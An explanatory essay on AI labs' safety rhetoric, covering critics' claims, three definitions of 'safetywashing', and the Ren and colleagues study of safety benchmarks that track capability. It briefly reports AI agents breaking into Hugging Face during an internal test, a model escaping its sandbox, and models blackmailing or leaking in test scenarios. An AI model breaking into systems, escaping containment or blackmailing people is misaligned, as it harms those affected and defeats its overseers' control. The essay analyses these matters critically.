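# Safety Rhetoric in AI Labs: Legal Protection, Reputation and Researchers' Sense of Responsibility

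## What AI labs say about safety and what critics say it is for

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and people usually name SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk runs, as the fourth. The leaders of these companies say publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they continue to build it and promise to do so carefully.

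"Safety rhetoric" here means everything a lab says in public about danger and safety, whether or not it is true or sincere. Critics say this talk serves the companies by protecting them in court, improving their reputation and easing the consciences of the people who do the work, while the models grow more powerful. Defenders answer that the worry is sincere, that it predates the companies and that voicing it is expensive.

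### Capability work and safety work

Technical staff at AI labs spend much of their time on capability work, which is research and engineering that makes models able to do more. Safety work tries to make models behave as people intend and to keep people from misusing them. Clark (2018) listed the two separately in written testimony for OpenAI to the US House of Representatives. He wrote that much of the company's research was about pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities, and one of his examples was a system that could beat human champions at the strategy game Dota 2. He described safety research as the study of how to keep increasingly powerful systems predictable and interpretable.

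Safety and capabilities are hard to separate in practice. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's statement from February 2023, called it "a false dichotomy" to talk about them separately, since the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. The statement presented InstructGPT and ChatGPT as early steps towards models that people can steer. Following instructions makes a model safer in one sense, but it also makes it a far better product.

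Yet in the same passage OpenAI wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise, which requires telling the two apart. Labs also make this distinction when they assign staff. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment (the effort to make a model's goals match what people want) and safety work. So the distinction is usable, though two honest people could classify the same project differently.

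### Warnings, assurances and commitments

Safety rhetoric comes in three forms: warnings, assurances and commitments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used all three in an address to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). A warning is a statement that the technology may cause serious harm. Amodei said that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people manage it poorly. An assurance is a statement that a product or practice is safe or under control. Amodei said that Anthropic believes it has "the best track record in the industry for preventing these risks". A commitment is a public promise to take, or refrain from, some action for the sake of safety. Amodei told the Council, "We will slow down as much as necessary."

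The public and the courts have reason to treat warnings, assurances and commitments differently. A warning alarms people, but it also conveys that the product is powerful. In a lawsuit it can help either side, because the company can argue that it told users or investors about the risk, and the plaintiff can use the same warning to show that the company knew. An assurance calms people, but if it turns out to be false, a plaintiff can use it to support a claim of deception. A commitment earns trust in advance, and anyone can later compare it with what the company did. Whether a judge could enforce it depends a good deal on how precisely the company worded it.

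The wording of these promises varies a lot. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger for the promise. The stated purpose of Amodei's promise to slow down is to make sure that what Anthropic releases is safe, but the promise has no trigger, and Anthropic decides how much slowing is necessary.

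Speakers also mix the forms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the same UN meeting that the company had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again, which combines an assurance with a commitment. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports him saying that a company should train a model only if it has strong grounds to think people can control it. This remark is harder to classify because a listener could easily take it as a promise by OpenAI, but Altman stated a rule for companies in general and did not quite promise that OpenAI would follow it.

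### From the founding of OpenAI to the calls for a slowdown

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its announcement (OpenAI, 2015) said that the potential benefits of human-level AI were hard to fathom, and that the damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly" was equally hard to imagine. The founders wanted AI to spread as widely "as is possible safely", according to the press release reproduced that day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). OpenAI's own page now says only "as possible". The 2018 Charter added a fear that the late stages of development would become a race with no time for precautions. In February 2023, a few months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI promised to "operate as if these risks are existential" and suggested that developers might need to coordinate a slowdown at critical junctures. A month later Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021,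 published *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It compared the possible impact of AI to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and said the company was not confident that things would go well.

Over the next two years the emphasis moved towards opportunity. Willison compared the yearly versions of the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings and found no mention of safety from 2024 onwards, although Fortune (2026) noted that the company still uses safety language when it discusses its mission online. In January 2026 Amodei complained about the shift in an essay covered by SiliconANGLE (2026). He wrote that talk of doom had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had often been exaggerated, but that the world was now "considerably closer to real danger". In April OpenAI published new principles without its old promise to step aside for a safer project, according to Euronews (2026). In July OpenAI's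 agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. On 12 September Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for capabilities to improve more slowly. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.

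### The critics' case as four claims

Critics of the labs disagree with one another. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, dismisses calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects that talk of extinction draws attention away from dangers that already exist, such as military systems that kill people. Both views appear in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Other critics fear AI more than the labs do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Anthropic's latest steps but wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at a deal with China.

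People who disagree this much about the danger can hardly be making a single accusation. Their case comes apart into four claims:

- Labs gain from safety rhetoric.
- Labs do not act as their own words would require.
- Safety rhetoric makes capability work go faster.
- Safety rhetoric lets researchers feel less responsible for what they build.

Critics differ on what labs gain from warning about AI's dangers. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rejects such criticism but usefully distinguishes several versions of it. Some critics see the warnings as hype, since a model clever enough to kill everyone would also be clever enough to do office work. Others see them as a distraction, because coverage of extinction takes space from issues such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to restrain them to their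 own advantage. If AI is too dangerous for most people to build, the government might trust only a few large companies with it. The Associated Press story adds public favour, influence over the terms of oversight, and the money that labs and their investors stand to make from share listings. Quartz made a milder version of the point about Amodei's January essay, writing that it "also reads as a positioning statement". Labs may also gain legal protection, since a company that has warned people about a risk may be harder to sue over it.

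The charge about conduct differs for each kind of statement. A lab can break a commitment, and an assurance can turn out to be false, but it is harder to show that a lab's conduct contradicts a warning. Critics say that nobody who believed such a warning would go on building, which assumes that stopping would make the world safer. A lab that expects its rivals to carry on regardless could believe its own warning and keep building. On 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, writing that if they did not, people would know that the call had been "just another bid for regulatory capture". Eleven days later, when Altman and Amodei spoke at the UN, ABC News observed that both companies had released new models since their first calls for pacing, though Amodei had said that pacing did not mean a halt.

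The claim about speed comes mostly from people who take the danger seriously. One commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion of the company's 2023 statement, recalled hearing from an Anthropic employee that the company meant to stay close to the leading labs but not lead, to avoid encouraging a race. After Anthropic released its model Claude, which appeared to be ahead of any other publicly available model, the commenter concluded that "the two ostensibly safety-minded orgs", OpenAI and Anthropic, were speeding up both hype and progress by racing each other.

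Safety rhetoric could also speed up AI development. A reputation for caution may attract talented people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. A lab may also argue that it must be at the frontier to make the frontier safe. OpenAI argues in its Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes part of the point, writing that Anthropic has more influence over other companies when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

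Critics also suspect that safety arguments ease individual employees' sense of responsibility, whether or not the arguments are correct. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the company's 2023 statement, quotes a critic at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. The critic feared that Anthropic's plan came down to "we are the good guys", meaning it would do a lot of capabilities research, gain influence, and then be more careful than everyone else. An engineer who believes this can see making a model more powerful as making the world safer. Amodei describes facing the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", and part of the answer was that a careful company could leave the total risk lower than if the company did not exist. Such reasoning does not reassure everyone, and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September 2026 and called for a pause.

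### Why one claim does not prove another

Each of these claims could be true while the others are false. A lab that wins customers by keeping all its promises gains from safety rhetoric, but its conduct also matches its words. Another lab might break its promises and face ridicule and lawsuits without gaining anything. A scrupulous lab could still speed up the field by attracting good researchers. And an engineer might feel better about the work for believing in the company's mission, even if the company did not make the models arrive any sooner.

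None of the four addresses intent, either. The word "cover" suggests deliberate concealment, but a statement can be both sincere and useful to the person who makes it. Altman gave a reason that fits both descriptions in September 2026, when he said that shifting focus to safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

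Amodei's plan, which he calls the "Race to the Top", works only if safety practices benefit the companies that adopt them. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the new recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Critics who show that Anthropic's safety talk attracts recruits are therefore repeating what its chief executive says openly, and they haven't shown that he is insincere. Alexander points out that Amodei was already discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is evidence about what Amodei believes, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic profits from the belief or speeds up the field by acting on it.

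## What counts as safetywashing

Critics often sum up their case against the labs as "safetywashing", which broadly means presenting work or conduct as safer, or as more about safety, than it is. But people use the word for at least three different faults, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

### From greenwashing to safetywashing

"Safetywashing" is modeled on "greenwashing", which environmentalists use when a company misleadingly presents itself or its products as good for the environment. The classic example is a hotel that leaves a card in the room asking guests to save the planet by reusing their towels. This also saves the hotel money, and Jay Westerveld, who coined "greenwashing", concluded that profit was often the real objective. "Humanewashing" misleads customers about animal welfare, for example with a picture of a rustic farm on a carton of factory-farmed eggs. "Ethics washing"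 is when a company professes support for the principles of AI ethics but ignores them or even works against them.

Scholl (2022) proposed "safetywashing" as a new word in a LessWrong post of the same name. A reader replied that people in AI ethics had been using it in 2018, so Scholl probably popularized the term rather than coined it. The post begins with the oil company Chevron, which owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. By Scholl's account, Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on advertisements about it. Scholl expected that as AI alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would "misleadingly portray themselves or their projects as more alignment-friendly than they are". The post's example was a start-up that wanted to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

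Another writer, on the Effective Altruism Forum, drafted a similar warning before noticing Scholl's. It listed ways a company might safetywash, such as setting up a safety team, showing it off to journalists and giving it little power. The writer worried that people would mistakenly take jobs at harmful companies, and that companies would have less reason to earn the label "safe" if they could get it without effort. Later uses of the term are looser. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, a post on the same forum, applies it to performative, low-effort gestures toward safety.

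### Three definitions

Under the first definition, a lab safetywashes when it misleads people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a high priority for the company. This is close to the Effective Altruism Forum post's wording, and it is the definition most similar to greenwashing. To prove it, a critic needs a public statement and a fact that contradicts the impression it gives. That fact could come from internal test results, or from staffing figures that don't match the lab's stated priorities.

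One commenter on that post objected that there is no agreed measure of whether a lab is doing safety correctly, as there is for a company's carbon emissions. Some researchers think making a model less biased is safety work, while others think it distracts from preventing catastrophe. The commenter feared that people would use "safety-washing" to attack anyone with a different view of the best approach, and the writer conceded the point. The objection has less force when a lab makes a specific claim, such as that it ran a certain test, because whether it ran the test doesn't depend on anyone's theory of safety.

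*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a paper that shares its title with Scholl's post, gives the second definition, which covers cases "where capability improvements are misrepresented as safety advancements". The definition rests on differential progress, meaning that a model's safety improves out of proportion to everything else. On this view, a technique that makes a model better at mathematics, law and truthfulness all at once is capability work, even if the lab publishes only the truthfulness result. A critic has to show that the gain came from general capability and that somebody reported it as progress on safety.

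The third definition comes from a 2025 argument on LessWrong about a research fellowship at Anthropic. One user complained that two papers from the latest round were not primarily about safety. One paper described a way to generate a training signal for tasks without labels, which the user thought improved capabilities about as much as any research could. The paper's claim to be about safety rested partly on better scores on TruthfulQA. The user objected that this test really measures whether a model knows the right answer when many people believe a wrong one.

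Another user then defined safetywashing as safety research "substantially skewed by the economical and reputational incentives of the organization" that employs the researchers. Either the researchers make reasoning errors that tend to benefit their employer, or the work as a whole is easier to explain by the employer's incentives than by a neutral concern about risk. The skew may be subconscious, and it may be spread across many people so that no one person is responsible for the result.

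This is by far the hardest of the three to establish, as the user who proposed it admitted, because "human self-deception and rationalization reaches deep". One weak paper doesn't prove it, since researchers everywhere write weak papers. A pattern would be more persuasive. If a team's mistakes nearly always favoured the company, or if its members chose quite different problems after leaving, incentives would start to look like the better explanation.

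### How Ren and colleagues tested safety benchmarks

Only the second of the three definitions is suited to statistical analysis. A benchmark is a standard test that lets researchers compare models. Ren and colleagues examined how much models' scores on safety benchmarks just reflect their general ability.

They first gave each model a capabilities score. They collected results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1 across models. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. If $B$ is the table of rescaled results, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and $PC_1$ is the list of weights, then the capabilities score of model $i$ is $(B \cdot PC_1)_i$. The score accounted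 for 70.8% of the variation in results among 26 chat models, which developers have tuned to converse and follow instructions, and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have had no such tuning.

Next they flipped the scores on each safety benchmark where necessary, so that higher always meant safer, and computed the benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if both rank the models in the same order, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

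Five invented models are enough to show the procedure:

| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks | Ignorance of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | −1.62 | 35 | 71 | 75 |
| B | 40 | 45 | −1.43 | 42 | 48 | 68 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 0.00 | 40 | 66 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 1.12 | 55 | 80 | 41 |
| E | 70 | 75 | 1.93 | 61 | 55 | 44 |

Model A's reasoning score of 30 is 1.41 standard deviations below the average, and its knowledge score of 50 is 0.88 below. Because there are only two tests and their scores rise together, the analysis gives each a weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$, so A's capabilities score is $(-1.41 - 0.88)/\sqrt{2} = -1.62$. For five models without ties, the Spearman correlation is $1 - \sum d^2/20$, where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. On truthfulness, only B and C swap ranks, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and the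 correlation is 0.9. For resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, the sum is 20 and the correlation is 0. For ignorance of weapons, the sum is 38 and the correlation is −0.9.

Suppose the lab that made E trains a larger model, F. If the pattern holds, F will probably beat E on truthfulness even if the lab did no safety work, and the lab could present the new score as progress on safety in a press release. It couldn't rely on this with the jailbreak test, because larger models don't tend to do better on it.

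The real results included all three patterns. These are the correlations for chat models on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.787 |
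| RuLES Red Team | Keeps to rules when users try to trick it | 0.161 |
| HarmBench, direct biochemical requests | Does not comply with harmful requests | −0.093 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for bioweapons | −0.875 |

Two ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.40 as low. By that standard, the benchmarks in the first four rows are in effect capability tests. QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The MT-Bench figure matters because OpenAI presented InstructGPT and ChatGPT as steps towards models that people can steer, and a more capable model will tend to please people more even if it has not become easier to control.

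About half the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. The paper got similar results when it compared benchmark scores with estimates of the computation used to train 21 of the 26 chat models. TruthfulQA's correlation with training computation was 0.831.

The choice of formula can determine whether a safety metric mostly tracks general capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. This is a useful safety property because it helps people decide when to double-check an answer. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1, a wrong one counts as 0, and lower scores are better. A weak model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is a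 strong model that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.0475, so the strong model looks about five times better. In the study, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with chat models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while a measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 0.201.

A high correlation shows only that a benchmark could be abused. As an example of actual abuse, Ren and colleagues cite Google DeepMind, which reported results on a version of the bias test BBQ as a safety metric for its Gemma models. In that version, the text of the question supplies the answer, and the test's creators had included it only for comparison with the ambiguous questions that measure bias. Its correlation with capabilities was 0.768. This is decent evidence of safetywashing in the second sense, but it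 gives little indication of whether anyone at Google DeepMind meant to mislead.

Some of the researchers had a stake in the results because they had helped create several of the benchmarks. HarmBench and ETHICS both share authors with the study, but HarmBench did well and ETHICS was among the worst, so the method does not seem to have consistently favored the researchers' own work. The study's age is a more serious limitation, since it covered open models from 2024 and earlier, and the figures may be quite different for the models that labs sell now.

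### Can a property improve with scale and still matter?

One objection is that truthfulness matters whatever causes it. If a larger model gives false medical information to fewer people, its users are safer, whether the improvement came from a safety team's work or from more computing power.

The researchers largely accept this. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), they write that they are "not claiming that safety properties and upstream general capabilities are orthogonal". They argue that safety researchers should spend their scarce effort on problems that persist or get worse as models become more capable, since labs will go on improving capabilities and the other problems will shrink anyway. The paper adds that a more capable model is not necessarily safer overall, because the capability gains that raise its TruthfulQA score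 also increase its knowledge of bioweapons.

This is a good answer to what a safety researcher should work on next, but it does less to show that a lab has misled anyone. A lab can accurately report a higher truthfulness score. The report becomes misleading if the lab credits its safety work for a gain that would have happened anyway, or asks for trust because of that gain. The answer also assumes that the benchmark measures the property it is meant to measure. The paper concedes that a high correlation might instead mean the test misses the dangerous cases, in which case the real problem would persist while the score improved.

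In the comments, a user called shash42 pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have usually had more safety work done on them. A correlation between safety and capability could therefore be partly the result of successful safety research, and it would then be perverse to hold it against the researchers. The co-author adamk agreed that correlations don't establish causes and called them a "practical starting point". Among base models, which have not had the later tuning in which developers do much of their safety training, the correlation with capability was still 0.697 for TruthfulQA and 0.905 for QuALITY. Safety tuning is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for the correlations on these two tests.

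Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation doesn't measure how much a score changes. If the five invented models had scored between 50.1 and 50.5 on truthfulness, in the same order, the correlation would still be 0.9, but a gain of 0.4 points would be of little use in marketing. adamk accepted this too. A benchmark is useful for safetywashing only if greater capability raises the score by enough to advertise.

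### Later tests of the finding

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, models read records of what an agent did and judge whether its behaviour was unsafe. Their accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with their MMLU scores. The share of harmless records they correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16. Both correlations come from the same answers, so whether R-Judge just measures capability depends on how one scores those answers. This fits what Ren and colleagues found with calibration.

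The audit also shows how easily small samples mislead. The correlation that ended at 0.16 was 0.85 when only nine models had been included. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, disappeared as the sample grew, with the correlation going from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which is better, but many belong to the same few families (eight are versions of Qwen 1.5), so they are not 26 independent pieces of evidence. Their very high and very low figures are probably reliable, but I would not rely on the difference between 0.35 and 0.45.

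Wang and colleagues gave models fictional scenarios with an opportunity to blackmail someone or leak information. Models with more knowledge tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. This is similar to the earlier finding by Ren and colleagues that knowledge of ethics rose with capability while sycophancy got worse.

Even a safety score that is independent of capability can mislead. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that researchers had already defined, while 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass rates. A pass rate doesn't account for how often a situation arises. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Yu and colleagues multiplied the failure rates by how often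 such requests occur in real conversations, and estimated about one failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and seven for hate and toxicity. A lab could advertise both refusal rates accurately and still mislead readers about the risk.

### Whether safetywashing requires intent

In the 2025 exchange about Anthropic's fellowship, participants disagreed over whether safetywashing has to be intentional. One said that, if the term is modelled on greenwashing, "accidental safetywashing" makes as little sense as accidental first-degree murder. Another replied that most greenwashing involves no conscious scheming.

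A defender of the papers knew several of the people involved and was confident that they cared about safety. The defender argued that deliberate deception was a more complicated explanation than honest error and so needed more evidence. The defender was also sure that some true believers would have resigned and said so if researchers were deceiving the public on purpose, and knew of none who had. The user who had proposed the third definition replied that nobody had alleged a deliberate plot. The user added that silence was weak evidence because some people had signed non-disclosure agreements, though Anthropic has said it does not plan to enforce them.

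The critic also said that anyone would be suspicious of "cigarette safety" researchers at a tobacco company. The defender thought the comparison failed because many of Anthropic's safety researchers came from a community worried about AI, while tobacco scientists did not usually come from a movement against smoking. That history is some evidence that Anthropic's researchers were sincere when they joined. It is weaker evidence about how years of salary, equity and friendly colleagues affect a person's judgement, which is the subject of the third definition.

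Most of the disagreement comes from mixing up the definitions. The second doesn't require intent, since Ren and colleagues write that people can present capability gains as safety gains "intentionally or not". They describe three ways this happens: companies do it for public relations, researchers describe their work as safety to win grants, and colleagues assume a paper is about safety because a well-known safety researcher wrote it. The third definition is meant specifically to cover people who mean well.

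That leaves the first definition, in which "misleading" could describe either an aim or an effect. The comparison with greenwashing supports reading it as an effect. Scholl guessed that some hotel managers put up their towel signs because they earnestly care, and that the signs probably do the environment a little good. A typology of ethics washing likewise ranges from companies that don't know better to companies that brazenly lie. So a lab can safetywash by accident under all three definitions, though this doesn't settle how much blame it deserves. An accuser who calls the safetywashing deliberate needs further evidence of what people inside the lab knew, such as a message showing they understood that a score would rise with model size.

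### Three test cases

The first case is a sincere safety team whose results help sales. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. If the lab describes the results accurately, it misleads nobody and the first definition does not apply. Under the second, the profit is irrelevant and what matters is whether safety improved more than capability did. Under the third, the profit is a reason to look closer. If the team found something that hurt sales and published it anyway, that would be good evidence that profit was not determining its work.

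The second case is an insincere announcement that happens to be true. Suppose a chief executive who privately thinks AI risk is nonsense wants to please regulators, and accurately announces that a new filter stops 95% of requests for help with bioweapons. If the filter reduces that danger without making the model more capable, it is genuine differential progress, so this is not safetywashing in the second sense. The executive's motive alone does not show that the engineers' research was skewed. The first definition applies only if the announcement also gives the impression that safety is a high priority for the company, which a plain statement of the filter's performance need not do.

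In the third case, a safety score rises only because the model is larger. If the lab presents this as progress in safety, it is safetywashing under the second definition, even if the lab is sincere. Under the first definition, it depends on the wording. "Our new model scores higher on TruthfulQA" is true, but "our safety research has made the model more truthful" is false. Under the third definition, a single score is not enough to decide, and one would have to ask why the lab chose that test. A lab that kept publishing its TruthfulQA results but stopped publishing its sycophancy results once they got worse would be hard to defend.

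## How safety rhetoric can serve a lab's reputation

Safetywashing is misleading, but a lab can also gain from accurate safety talk. Customers, investors, recruits and politicians can all reward a lab that sounds careful.

### What each audience can offer

A business that gives an AI agent access to its files can't know beforehand whether the agent will leak or delete them. It has to rely partly on what it knows about the company that made the agent, so a reputation for caution could decide a sale between two equally capable models. Labs address this need in their own publications. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analysed 75 safety documents from three chatbot companies and concluded that the documents present the companies as "proactive stewards of AI" while limiting outside oversight. Their close reading of how the texts build authority can show how the companies want to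 look, but not whether any customer believed them.

Investors want a company that will make a lot of money and won't be destroyed by a scandal or a ban. A lab's warnings about AI suggest to them that its product is powerful, while its assurances about safety ease their fears of ruin. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the labs used his post as a chance to show off their own safety efforts, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. They did so just when they needed fresh capital before listing their shares. Anthropic evidently thinks reputation matters financially, since Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that its prospectus lists damage to Dario Amodei's reputation as a risk factor.

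Some of the most useful evidence on how an employer's reputation affects recruits comes from outside AI. Vanessa Burbano, a management scholar, ran two field experiments, published in 2016 as *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*. She offered real short-term jobs on two online labour marketplaces, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Elance, and told a randomly chosen group of prospective workers about the employer's social responsibility. On both sites, these workers asked for less pay than those who had not received the information. Because the groups were chosen at random, the information probably caused the difference.

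Burbano's workers were doing small online jobs and knew almost nothing else about the employer, whereas an AI researcher can ask friends what a lab is really like, so the effect may be weaker at frontier labs. But even a weak effect would be valuable. If a lab pays 1,000 researchers $500,000 each, a reputation that lowered their pay demands by 2% would save it $10 million a year. The lab probably gains more from how its reputation affects who applies, given Amodei's account of candidates who chose Anthropic over rivals because of some responsible practice. The benefit lasts only while recruits believe what they were told, and Coxon had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic before he quit.

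Politicians can offer labs contracts, access and a say in the rules. They have some reason to be seen with a careful company, because voters are uneasy about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so either could still gain one.

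The people in office were much less receptive. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported the administration's objection that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". So how much a lab gained politically in Washington in 2026 by urging caution depended heavily on which politicians it was trying to please.

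### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that draws on hype and adds to it. He was complaining about academics and journalists who take a company's boasts at face value and turn them into warnings. If a social media company boasts that it can steer people's behaviour, a critic who warns that it is doing so also tells advertisers that the product works. Critics of AI labs extend the idea to the labs' own warnings about their products.

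Safety warnings that could also promote AI are easy to find. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described "self-sovereign" agents that might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, and compared them to "autonomous digital corporations". He meant this as a warning about loss of control, but an investor could read it as a description of a very large market.

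Warnings about AI work as advertising only if buyers are impressed by the power without being put off by the danger. A company deciding whether to give an agent its passwords would find the danger hard to overlook. Coxon also denied that the warnings were advertising. In the thread announcing his resignation, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt", and added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, the labs tone their warnings down, which would make little sense if they were using danger to sell their products. Coxon had just accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly, so he had little reason to promote them.

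### Warnings as a distraction

Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, told the Associated Press that talk of unproven threats is more comfortable for Silicon Valley than talk of data centres' environmental impact, hacking incidents, mass surveillance or the use of AI in war. This is plausible because a future catastrophe has no victims yet who could sue, and the labs are among the leading experts on it. By contrast, a town that objects to a data centre has a specific grievance and can demand a specific remedy.

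There is decent evidence that researchers' worries have differed from those prominent in public debate. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and O'Donovan and colleagues contrasted this with the risk's prominence in media and policy. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

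We can't conclude from that mismatch that the labs caused it, or that talk of extinction made people forget their other concerns. In the October 2026 poll, taken after weeks of headlines about AI escaping control, Americans were about as likely to want the government to protect the country's workforce as to want it to keep AI under human control, so if the labs hoped to distract people from jobs, they failed. Legislators may have time for fewer issues than voters care about, so the charge could still be true of them, but showing that would take evidence about bills and hearings.

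Some present harms are now of the kind that safety warnings describe. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they harmed a company and gave people who fear a loss of control their best example so far. The charge that these warnings distract from present harms is more convincing for surveillance and weapons, which a lab can leave out of a speech about superintelligence without anyone noticing.

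### Warnings as a bid for favourable rules

R Street, a free-market think tank, warns that laws meant to make AI safer carry a serious risk of regulatory capture. Suppose a new law requires $20 million of testing before anyone may release a large model. A lab with revenue of $20 billion would spend a thousandth of it on the tests, while a start-up with $15 million in the bank couldn't afford them. A rule requiring companies to keep their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secret would do even more damage to those that publish them. Either rule might be sensible on safety grounds and still protect the largest labs from competition.

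David Sacks calls the labs' appeals for a slowdown a bid for this kind of advantage. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence drives decisions that make AI "less transparent and more consolidated", a milder claim that doesn't assume a deliberate plan. Economists call this mixture of motives "Baptists and bootleggers", after Bruce Yandle's 1983 observation that both groups favoured bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists because they disapproved of drink and the bootleggers because the bans helped their own sales. A lab has both kinds of motive if it fears AI and would also profit from strict licensing.

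The accusers also have interests, and Sacks, for example, is a venture capitalist. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the story that AI safety is a corporate influence campaign, because they want AI left unregulated. Johnston concedes that the groups warning about AI are also well funded. We can't tell from either side's funding whether a given rule would entrench the big labs.

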